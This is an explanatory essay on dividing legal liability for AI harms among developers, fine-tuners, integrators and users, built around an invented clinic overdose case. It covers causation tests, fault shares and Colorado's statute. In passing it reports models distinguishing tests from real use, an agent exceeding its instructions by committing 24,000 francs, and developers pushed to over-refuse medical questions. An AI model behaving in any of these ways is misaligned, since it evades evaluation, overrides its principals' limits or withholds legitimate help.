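# Apportioning responsibility for AI harms among developers, fine-tuners, integrators and users

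## The parties in an AI supply chain and the questions the law asks about them

In liability law, apportionment means dividing one loss among several people or firms that each helped cause it. This is often necessary with artificial intelligence because few AI products have a single maker. One firm trains a general-purpose model, a second adapts it to a particular trade, a third builds it into a product, and a hospital, a bank or a private person uses the product. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *AI and liability* (2026), so it cannot be made to pay compensation if the product injures someone. The loss must fall on some of the people and companies that made or used the system, or stay with the victim.

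The rules for dividing that cost mostly predate AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, states that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and negligence is failing to take reasonable care.) Some states may eventually treat AI models as products, which would bring in stricter rules, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

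In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It concludes that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most such harms, but it does not bind courts. The American Law Institute, a private body that restates the common law for judges and lawyers, approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. Much of the subject is therefore still informed prediction about what courts will do.

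### What each party controls, knows and can change

The developer trains the base model. It chooses the data, runs the tests and trains in the first safeguards. Its powers after that depend on how it releases the model. Under closed release, the model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which connects other firms' software to the model. According to Ramakrishnan, this control lets the developer watch for suspicious use, ask for proof of age or profession, and cut a customer off. Under open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone can then download, copy and retrain the model, and the developer cannot withdraw what it has released.

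*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria et al., 2026) observes that developers know their models' limits and common failures, but not how customers will use the models. Even their knowledge of limits and failures is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Dangerous capabilities can therefore go unnoticed.

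The fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on narrower material such as medical questions and answers, which changes how the model behaves. It can work through a closed developer's API, which produces a derivative copy that the developer can still monitor and withdraw, or download open weights and train on its own machines, where the developer sees nothing. Ramakrishnan points out that either route can remove safeguards that the developer trained in. The fine-tuner knows its own data and tests, but often has no access to the design and training decisions it builds on.

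The integrator turns a model into a product. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, connects the model to databases and tools, and decides which checks an answer must pass before a person reads it. Because the product depends on the base model, an update to that model can introduce new errors without the integrator's knowledge, and the integrator may have no way to reverse the change, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) noted in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. According to Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, some small companies that sell directly to customers lack the access or bargaining power to fix a risk they have spotted, and need a way to report it to the supplier that can.

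The user knows the setting, such as who the patient is, how urgent the decision is and what would follow from a wrong answer. A user can check an output, ignore it or stop using the system. But users tend not to know where the model fails, even when someone further up the chain does. The victim may be the user or someone who had no part in producing the output, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient.

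The term "deployer" has more than one meaning in this field. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the deployer is whoever puts a system to use, and the "provider" is the firm that develops it. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firms in between, which adapt a model for a narrower purpose. "Deployer liability" may therefore mean the liability of a hospital or of the hospital's software supplier.

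Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge does not automatically pass down the chain to the user. Firms keep what they know to themselves, mostly for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from the way two firms' components interact, and appear only once the whole system is running. The last is the hardest for liability law, since each firm could test its own part carefully and still miss the danger.

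Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this kind of interaction with a hypothetical hospital. A company updates its speech-to-text model, which improves overall but now mishears a few medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patients' electronic records. A second company's model reads those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It begins to underestimate the risk for some patients, so doctors respond to them more slowly. The sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists, and each firm can plausibly blame another. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

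The closest real supply chain to have reached the courts is shorter. It involves Character.AI, a public chat platform built on large language models. Such a firm decides how the model is presented to users and which safety settings surround it, but relies on models and infrastructure behind the scenes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of several suits over harm to teenagers, a federal court in Florida declined in 2025 to dismiss the case. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related suits, filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Both companies had faced claims over the same chatbot, but because they settled, no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to each. Real disputes of this kind have so far produced little guidance on how to divide responsibility, which is one reason to use an invented case.

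### An overdose at a clinic

A clinic uses a chatbot to answer its staff's questions about medicines. A nurse preparing an injection types a question that assumes the usual dose is 50 milligrams, when it is 5. The chatbot confirms 50, the nurse gives the injection, and the patient, who did nothing wrong, suffers a loss of $1,000,000.

Four things went wrong. The developer's base model tends to accept false premises that are stated confidently. The fine-tuner gave that model medical training, which as a side effect weakened its warnings about risky answers. The integrator, which built the chatbot, left out a dose check. This ordinary software would have compared the dose in each answer with the limit in a drug reference. The nurse did not look the answer up. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work (vicarious liability), so the nurse's employer, the clinic, is the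 fourth party to the case.

### Three questions inside one

Anyone who asks who is responsible for the overdose is asking three things at once.

One yes-or-no question is whether a given party is a cause of the harm at all. Under the but-for test, conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. All four parties may be causes under either test.

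Four yes answers do not settle what share of the loss each party should ultimately bear. To decide that, a court might compare how blameworthy each party's conduct was, which is called relative fault, or try to measure how much each party contributed causally. Two parties can be causes in the same sense and still deserve very different shares. For example, the nurse's lapse took a few seconds, while the developer's flaw may have survived months of testing.

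Another question is whom the patient may collect from. The answer depends less on blame than on who should bear the effort and risk of pursuing the other parties.

The but-for and NESS tests are used only to decide whether a party caused a harm. Market-share liability settles both causation and how much each party pays. When nobody can identify the true source of a harm, each possible source pays in proportion to its share of the relevant market, and that share also stands in for proof of causation. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to compare market-share liability with the but-for test as if they served the same purpose.

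Keeping the questions separate also affects how strong some familiar arguments are. Reed and colleagues object that putting the full burden on any one party makes it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulation, but people make the same objection about damages. The objection is strong against leaving the whole loss with one party permanently, but weaker against letting a patient collect everything from one party if that party can then recover most of the money from the others.

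### What makes a party liable

Causation alone makes nobody pay. In a negligence claim the patient has to establish several other things about each defendant.

The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care. In American law, a firm has a general duty to avoid physically harming anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, as an article in Lawfare explains. A claim against a firm high up the chain may be harder to win under English law. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the taskforce's view that the maker of a narrow tool for radiologists may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee. In the overdose case, the developer would argue that it never sold a medical product, but the fine-tuner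 could hardly argue this because it trained the model for medicine.

The defendant must also have breached its duty by failing to act as a reasonable person in its position would have. The taskforce thinks that professionals who exercise no oversight over an AI system's outputs are likely to be negligent, which weakens the clinic's position.

The defendant's breach, and not merely its activity, must have caused the injury. Suppose the developer was careless because it tested its model too little. Under Ramakrishnan's analysis, the patient would need to show that more testing would have prevented the overdose, for example by leading the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard. If the extra tests would have missed the flaw, the claim fails even though the developer was careless and its model was involved.

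Finally, the harm must lie within the scope of the defendant's liability. It has to be of a foreseeable kind, and an intervening act by someone else can break the chain of causation. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the firm should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as saying that liability is "highly likely" where a system does harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In the overdose case, the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to check was an intervening act. That argument seems weak, because it is highly foreseeable that a busy nurse will rely on a chatbot that exists to answer nurses' questions.

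### Who pays the patient, and who pays in the end

If different defendants cause separate injuries, a court can hold each one liable for the injury it caused. If the clinic had also dropped the patient and broken her arm, the clinic alone would be liable for the arm. The overdose is an indivisible harm, a single injury that nobody can divide into a part caused by the developer and a part caused by the nurse. Most apportionment law concerns harms like this.

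Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole award from any one liable party. Under several liability, each party owes the victim only its own share. A party that has paid more than its share may have a claim against the others for the excess, known as a contribution claim. In an example from English law close to the running case, hospitals owe their patients a duty that they cannot hand over to a contractor. A National Health Service hospital trust would therefore be liable to a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool, and could not defend itself by blaming the tool's developer. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the trust could then seek contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

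The choice between these rules matters most when one of the parties cannot pay. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a court assigns each of the four parties a quarter of the loss and that the fine-tuner is bankrupt.

| Rule | Patient receives | Clinic bears | Developer bears | Integrator bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $750,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint and several liability, clinic pays first | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
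| Joint and several liability with reallocation | $1,000,000 | about $333,333 | about $333,333 | about $333,333 |

The fine-tuner is bankrupt and cannot pay its $250,000, so someone else must bear the loss. Under several liability, the patient bears it. Under plain joint and several liability, it falls on whichever party the patient chose to pursue, here the clinic, whose contribution claim against the fine-tuner is worth nothing. Under reallocation, the parties that can still pay split it. All three rules assign the same four shares of responsibility and differ only in who bears the risk of insolvency.

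American states have not converged on any one of them. The American Law Institute's *Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a restatement of the law, sets out five alternative tracks for indivisible harm: the three in the table and two hybrids. One hybrid makes a party jointly liable only if its share of responsibility reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 50 percent, nobody in the example would reach it, and the patient would again recover $750,000. The other hybrid treats types of damages differently, so a victim might collect all medical bills from any one defendant but collect from each only its share of the compensation for pain. Georgia's statute makes damages several, meaning each defendant owes only its own share, and rules out any right of contribution, according to *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), a survey of the states by the law firm White and Williams.

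The taskforce expects firms in the chain to allocate liability mainly by contract, through warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another's loss) and caps. These terms do not normally bind a patient who has signed nothing, but they can override the shares that a court would otherwise set between, say, integrator and developer. A&O Shearman describe the firms in the middle as squeezed, because an integrator's customers may insist on protection while its upstream supplier refuses to give any. Hopkins and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever a few large model providers can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms.

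One way to choose among these rules is to place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Many economists and lawyers favor this approach because it gives that party a reason to act next time. In the overdose case the obvious candidate is the integrator, since adding a dose check is simpler than retraining a base model. But the cost of prevention includes the cost of discovering the risk. If the developer knew that its model tends to accept confidently stated premises and the integrator did not, a warning from the developer might have cost even less.

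### Three versions of the overdose

The facts so far do not establish how the four failures combined, and the tests of causation differ in how they treat that point. The case therefore has three variants, each with the same patient and the same $1,000,000.

1. Every failure was necessary. If the developer, the fine-tuner, the integrator or the nurse had done better, the patient would have received the right dose.
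2. Either of two failures would have sufficed. The base model's flaw would have produced the overdose without a warning even if the fine-tuner had done its work well, and the fine-tuner's training would have done so even on a sound base model. Correcting one of them alone would have changed nothing.
3. Nobody can identify the model that gave the answer. The chatbot passes each question to one of several developers' models, and the integrator kept no record of which one replied.

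The but-for test works well for the first variant. In the second, neither the developer nor the fine-tuner counts as a cause under that test, because each can truthfully say that the overdose would have happened anyway. The NESS test was developed largely to avoid that result. In the third, neither test can identify the developer, because the patient cannot show whose model was involved.

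## The but-for test with shares set by relative fault

In the first variant of the overdose, every failure was necessary. Negligence law handles this case in two steps. A court first excludes from liability any defendant whose carelessness made no difference to the outcome. It then divides the loss among the rest by relative fault, usually by having a jury assign percentages.

The best argument for combining the steps is that each covers a weakness in the other. Causation alone cannot rank the parties, since all four are but-for causes of the overdose. Fault alone would make firms pay for carelessness that hurt nobody. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits no one. The police may ticket her, but nobody can sue her for negligence. With both steps, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, and a careless firm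 owes more the worse its conduct was. Courts have also long used this method, so they can apply it to a new kind of party, such as a fine-tuner, without waiting for a legislature.

### What the court has to imagine

To apply the but-for test, a court compares what happened with an imagined alternative, and the choice of alternative decides many AI cases. The court should imagine the same party acting with reasonable care. If it instead imagined that the developer had never existed, there would be no model, no chatbot and no overdose, and the developer would count as a cause of everything anyone did with its model.

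Choi observes that the use of an AI system is often enough to prove factual causation, as when a self-driving car hits a highway barrier. The plaintiff must still link the injury to the developer's carelessness, which scholars call "tortious-aspect causation", according to Ramakrishnan. Choi accepts that this link is harder to prove when the developer claims that extra safety measures would have made no difference.

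The first variant assumes that better conduct by the developer would have prevented the overdose. A real patient would have to prove it. Suppose she alleges that the developer should have tested whether its model accepts false premises. Suppose also that there is a 70 percent chance the test would have exposed the flaw and, if it had, a 60 percent chance that fixing it would have changed the answer the nurse received. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), and a civil claimant has to show a probability above 50 percent.

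She might do better by alleging that the developer should have warned its customers. It is hard to prove that a customer would have acted on a warning, so many courts apply a "heeding presumption", which lets such a claim reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. The result may therefore depend on which omission her lawyers choose to allege, even though the firm, the flaw and the injury are the same in both claims.

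The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability (liability without fault) for advanced AI, considers this a serious defect in negligence law. He argues that AI models are so opaque that victims will struggle to connect a missing test to a particular malfunction. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which also concerned a prescription drug overdose. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, the patient's case could proceed despite the 42 percent figure.

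Weil's second objection is that negligence law concerns precautions taken within an activity, so it cannot reach the decision to release a model whose dangerous behavior nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A broader imagined alternative, such as not releasing the model at all, makes causation easier to prove but carelessness harder. The patient could easily show that she would not have overdosed without the release. But she would also have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have withheld a widely useful model because it sometimes agrees with confident mistakes, which seems hopeless on the facts of the overdose.

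The standard of care matters for the same reason. Under the usual standard of reasonable care, a court can find that a whole industry tests too little. Choi suggests that the "customary care" standard, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, may fit AI better while its methods are changing quickly. Under that standard, a developer that didn't test for false premises would probably not have been careless if established practice didn't include such testing.

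### The first variant in numbers

Suppose the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the fine-tuner, which sold medical training without checking how it affected the model's warnings. The jury assigns 30 percent to the integrator for leaving out a cheap dose check, and 10 percent each to the developer and the clinic. The chatbot gets no share, and the firms can't escape liability by blaming it, at least in California. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a 2025 law there bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a standalone defense.

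The fine-tuner is insolvent, so its $500,000 share is missing.

| Rule | Patient receives | Developer bears | Integrator bears | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, developer pays first | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability with proportional reallocation | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |

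Under several liability, the patient loses half her compensation. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer. The developer can then recover $300,000 from the integrator and $100,000 from the clinic, but its claim against the fine-tuner is worthless, so it bears $600,000 of the loss with only a tenth of the fault.

Under proportional reallocation, the court divides each solvent party's percentage of fault by their combined total, which here is 50. The developer therefore bears 10/50 of the loss, the integrator 30/50 and the clinic 10/50. Each pays twice its original share, but the ratio among them is still 1:3:1.

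The hybrid rule, which imposes joint liability only on parties whose share of fault reaches a threshold, would not help this patient. With a threshold of 50 percent, only the party with no money would be jointly liable.

Reallocation fits the idea of relative fault best, because the patient recovers everything and the solvent parties keep the proportions the jury chose. The integrator can fairly complain that it pays $300,000 for someone else's carelessness. But somebody has to bear that sum, and the integrator at least chose to build on the fine-tuner's model, while the patient had no say in the matter.

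### Why negligence may suit general-purpose models

Dividing a loss by fault makes sense only if liability should depend on fault. Most scholars of AI liability have preferred stricter rules, under which a developer could owe damages even if it had been careful. But Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models at the start of the supply chain.

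His central argument concerns benefits that a developer creates but cannot charge for. In one of his examples, which is close to the overdose case, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves may train the model to refuse far more often than is good for the public. Its interests would match the public's if it had to pay only when its decision to answer was unjustified. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model than for a narrow one because the general-purpose model has many more uses that the developer might cut back.

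Supporters of strict liability reply that the state could impose it and separately subsidize whatever produces public benefits, an argument Ramakrishnan attributes to Weil and to Steven Shavell, an economist of law. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about dosage questions, since each answer would still carry the same risk of liability. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change that decision, and he doubts that any government could run one.

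He also considers a developer that supplies its model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks that the university may properly be liable, but that no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything others might do to the model, so it cannot easily insure against the consequences. This reasoning helps the developer only partly in the overdose case, because the base model already tended to accept false premises before the fine-tuner made matters worse.

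Negligence also covers conduct that other rules do not. Product liability applies only when someone sells or commercially distributes a product, so it would not cover a developer that let thieves steal a dangerous model, or one whose model caused harm during internal use.

Ramakrishnan also makes an argument about disasters too large for the developer to pay for. He imagines a firm worth $5 billion whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm if the firm takes no precautions. The firm can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below follow from his figures. The firm can lose no more than the $5 billion it has, while society bears the whole harm.

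| Program | Cost | Remaining risk | Firm's expected cost if always liable | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about money chooses the basic program. Under negligence, it can escape liability by being careful enough. If courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the firm upgrades, because that program costs it $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one. If courts required the comprehensive program, the firm would still choose the basic one and risk liability, because by Ramakrishnan's figures complying would cost $200 million. The incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, which he calls significant, is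 therefore too small to change the firm's choice. Negligence does better than strict liability here only if courts set a standard that the firm would rather meet than risk bankruptcy.

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, and he wants courts to widen that protection. To make carelessness easier to prove, he would also let juries infer it from a model's plainly flawed behavior.

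### Colorado's statute

Colorado has written relative fault into a law about automated decisions. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. Its liability section, 6-1-1707, applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination, so it would not govern the overdose.

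The act divides the supply chain into deployers and developers. A deployer is a business that uses the technology, such as an employer or a bank. Developers include anyone who builds or sells a covered system, makes a component meant for one, or substantially modifies a system so that the act covers it. A model developer, a fine-tuner and an integrator could therefore all count as developers.

A court may hold either group liable under subsection 1 of the liability section. Subsection 2 requires the court to allocate fault among them "based on their relative fault for the violation". The section lists no factors for setting the percentages. Subsection 3 stops defendants from using the section to shift a share onto the claimant where existing law would not allow that.

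Subsection 4 provides that the section creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, reads this as ruling out joint and several liability. Another firm, Finnegan, reads it as adding none beyond what existing law provides, which is closer to the text.

The existing law probably includes Colorado's general statute on dividing fault, section 13-21-111.5. According to the practice guide *Non-Party Liability*, the statute was meant to soften the harsh result of making one of several wrongdoers pay for everything. Defendants can ask the jury to assign fault to a firm that nobody has sued, but they need evidence that the absent firm owed the victim a duty and was liable. This matters in a long supply chain because, under several liability, the victim does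 not get the money for any share of fault that a defendant shifts to an absent or bankrupt firm.

Subsection 5 makes a developer liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and that the system materially influenced the decision. Suppose a firm sells a tool for scoring loan applicants and a landlord uses it to screen tenants. The firm is not liable under the section, even if it could easily have foreseen the misuse. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer may have to guard against foreseeable uses that it never intended. The subsection therefore excludes some developers entirely from a scheme that otherwise divides liability by relative fault, and it gives developers a reason to define their intended uses narrowly. Subsection 8 limits this effect by preserving any separate liability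 under state law. Under subsection 6, deployers remain liable for their own acts and omissions, including unintended uses if the developer made the disclosures that the act requires.

Subsection 7 voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions, except where a developer made its disclosures and its customer used the system in an unintended way. Insurance remains lawful. Without this subsection, a large developer's standard terms could override the court's percentages. Goodwin expects the rule to lead both sides to test their systems more. Colorado's general statute on dividing fault, C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5, already voids similar clauses in construction contracts, on the reasoning that workplaces become safer if every business answers for its own actions.

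The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made from that day. The implementing rules were still in draft in October 2026. That month, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the state to allow at least twelve months after the final rules. The draft kept the January date, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave it as the deadline on November 20. No court has yet had to set numerical shares of "relative fault" under the act.

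### Grading shares by intent

Hilbert (2026) proposes one way to produce those numbers in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in PNAS in October. Hilbert, a communication scholar, starts from the fact that machine learning cannot begin until a person chooses a goal for the system to optimize. People make further deliberate choices at every later stage. He sorts these choices into five layers, which fit the overdose roughly as follows.

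| Layer | What people choose there | Party in the overdose case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | Developer |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | Developer and fine-tuner |
| 2. Deployment | Instructions, safeguards and audience | Integrator |
| 3. Use | The particular question | Nurse |
| 4. Duty of care | Watching for harm and correcting it | Clinic, and any firm operating the chatbot |

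A party's responsibility then depends on how specifically it intended the output and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a model to a die. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows what it will show. Someone who makes a fair die chooses the odds but not the result of any throw, and is responsible for a bad result only to the extent that the design made it foreseeable. A language model is a die with a vast number of sides. Its developer chose the process that made some words more likely than others, but did not choose the words the nurse read.

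For each layer, Hilbert would have a court decide whether the choice belongs to that party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party bears under ordinary comparative fault. He accepts joint and several liability where the harm is indivisible, as the overdose is, so his percentages would determine only what the defendants owe one another.

The layers are a useful checklist. They make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody is responsible for an output that nobody chose, and they draw attention to the integrator's decision to offer the chatbot to nurses without a dose check. They are less useful for setting shares, because Hilbert's two criteria can conflict and Hilbert does not say how to weigh them against each other. The nurse had the most specific intent, since she typed the figure of 50 milligrams herself, but foreseeability points to firms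 further up the chain, which could expect busy nurses to make such slips.

Specific intent has a deeper problem as a measure of blame for accidents. The integrator specifically intended its chatbot to give nurses correct doses. The integrator's fault was leaving out the check, which is ordinary carelessness.

### Whether the percentages measure anything

Critics of relative fault can fairly ask what "30 percent" is a percentage of. A nurse's lapse and a fine-tuner's business decision cannot be measured in a common unit, so if a second jury said 20 percent, nobody could show that either jury had made a mistake.

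The obvious unit for measuring fault is money. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose the integrator could have spent $20,000 on a dose check to prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and the fine-tuner could have spent $300,000 on better training to prevent $900,000. Both were careless by Hand's test, but it doesn't determine who was more careless. The integrator's precaution would have prevented ten times its cost in expected harm and the fine-tuner's three times, so dividing their combined fault by these ratios gives the integrator 77 percent and the fine-tuner 23 percent. But the net benefit would have been $180,000 for the integrator's precaution and $600,000 for the fine-tuner's, so dividing fault by net benefit reverses the shares. Exact figures for costs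 and risks would not remove the need to choose between the two methods.

Juries may also base the percentages on things other than conduct. In some states, victims who bear more than half the fault recover nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Best and Donohue found juries in those states less likely to put a victim above 50 percent than juries elsewhere. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the states might explain the gap, but jurors may be choosing the number that produces the result they want.

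Defenders of relative fault can reply that the judgment, though not a measurement, starts from observable facts. *Operational Agency* (2026) lists some of these facts for developers: whether the safeguards were brittle or robust, whether the design included human oversight, and what constraints the developer chose in training. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can consider such facts without understanding a model's inner workings, just as they can judge a careless driver without neuroscience.

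Yao would add the log of what the user and the system did. In one of his cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A log can show where the agent went beyond its instructions. In the overdose case, a log would show the nurse's question and the missing warning, which would help compare the nurse's fault with the firms'. It would not help compare the developer's fault with the fine-tuner's, because both failed during training, before the conversation began.

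This kind of evidence can often support a ranking of fault. A jury that heard it could reasonably find the fine-tuner more at fault than the nurse, but it could not justify a share of 50 percent rather than 45. Hilbert accepts this, writing that the law has always divided shares by a rule and has never treated them as precise probabilities. An equal split would avoid the false precision, but it would treat the nurse's lapse as being as serious as the fine-tuner's, which is less accurate than a rough percentage.

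The imprecision matters more when the injured person bears the cost of a mistake than when solvent firms do. Suppose another jury, on the same evidence, moved 10 points from the insolvent fine-tuner to the integrator. Under several liability, the patient would receive $600,000 instead of $500,000. With reallocation, she would receive $1,000,000 under either verdict, and the integrator's bill would rise from $600,000 to about $667,000. Arbitrary percentages are therefore a strong reason to reject several liability when one party cannot pay, but a much weaker objection to dividing the loss by fault among firms that can.

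## The NESS test and shares set by causal contribution

In the second variant of the overdose, the developer and the fine-tuner each introduced a flaw, and the integrator omitted the dose check. Without the check, either flaw is enough to cause the overdose. Suppose also that the clinic is blameless, because the integrator had assured it that software compared every dose with a drug reference.

Under the but-for test, only the integrator is a cause. A dose check by the integrator would have stopped the wrong answer wherever it came from, whereas the developer's flaw and the fine-tuner's flaw would each have produced it without the other. The developer and the fine-tuner therefore each escape liability because the other was also careless, and the integrator owes the whole $1,000,000. If the integrator is bankrupt, the patient recovers nothing, even if the other two firms could pay.

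### Completing a sufficient set

The NESS test avoids this result because it requires only that conduct be a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm, even if the harm would have occurred without that conduct.

The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1843 that an effect rarely follows from a single event. A fire needs fuel and oxygen as well as a spark. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied this to lawsuits. They wrote that a condition can be "necessary because it is required to complete this set", even if another set was present too. According to Wright and Puppe's history in *Causation* (2016), lawyers paid little attention to the point, partly because Hart and Honoré treated it as a preliminary to their main project, which was to work out which members of the set ordinary speakers would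 call "the cause". Richard Wright, an American law professor, dropped that project in a 1985 article, developed the preliminary point and named it NESS. Ingeborg Puppe, a German legal scholar, had published much the same test in 1980 without knowing Hart and Honoré's work.

The nurse asked her question, the integrator left out the check, and the base model had its flaw. These three facts were together enough for an overdose, but the first two would not have been enough without the flaw, so the developer is a cause under the test. The fine-tuner is also a cause, because replacing the developer's flaw with the fine-tuner's gives a second sufficient set. The missing check is necessary to both sets, so the integrator is a cause too. The nurse's question is also part of both sets, but the clinic owes nothing because asking it was not careless.

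This test of the developer's flaw leaves the fine-tuner's flaw out of one list of conditions without assuming that it was absent. If a harm has only one sufficient set, as in the first variant, every condition necessary to the set is also necessary to the harm, so NESS and the but-for test agree.

NESS also covers cases where no single failure would have been enough. A chatbot might put each question to three models and accept any answer that at least two of them give. If all three wrongly confirm a dose of 50 milligrams, no single error is necessary, because the other two models would outvote a correct answer, and none is sufficient alone. But any two of the errors are sufficient together, and each is necessary to that pair, so all three developers are causes.

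Some defenders of the but-for test try to reach the same results by describing the injury more fully. If the injury is "an overdose from a doubly flawed model", both flaws were necessary for it. Wright and Puppe reply that this method could make anything a cause, even the hat the victim was wearing, if the description mentions it. Other defenders test the two flaws as a pair, since correcting both would have prevented the overdose. This gives the right result here, but an irrelevant fact could also pass the test if it were paired with a real cause.

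### The Third Restatement

The American Law Institute's 2010 restatement of the law on physical and emotional harm keeps the but-for test as the general rule in section 26. Section 27 adds a rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have caused the harm at the same time even without the others, each counts as a factual cause. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) traces the rule to *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case about two fires that destroyed a property.

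Section 27 fits the second variant awkwardly. Without the fine-tuner's flaw, the developer's flaw would have been a but-for cause. But if the integrator had also included the dose check, it would have caught the error. The section therefore covers the developer only if "the other acts" means the duplicate flaw and not the missing check. Wright and Puppe complain that the section's wording is an ambiguous version of the but-for test, although the official comments rely on NESS. Under the comments, the developer's flaw is plainly a cause.

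American courts have not settled on NESS. Garmisa (2021) reported that Massachusetts's highest court concluded that the but-for standard suits most cases, including those with several alleged causes. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about a drug user's death, the US Supreme Court required but-for causation. However, Wright and Puppe cite *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), in which a federal appeals court accepted the NESS test but found that the claimants had not met it. They believe that few judges have heard of the test and that those who understand it generally adopt it.

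A developer that counts as a cause under the NESS test might still escape liability if the duplicate cause was innocent. Suppose the fine-tuner had taken every reasonable precaution and its training weakened the warnings anyway. The developer could then argue that the patient would have suffered the same harm without anyone's carelessness. Wright and Puppe accept this limit, but they treat it as a rule about responsibility, not causation. The argument is much less attractive when the duplicate cause is another firm's carelessness, because accepting it from both firms would let both escape liability.

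### Material contribution in English law

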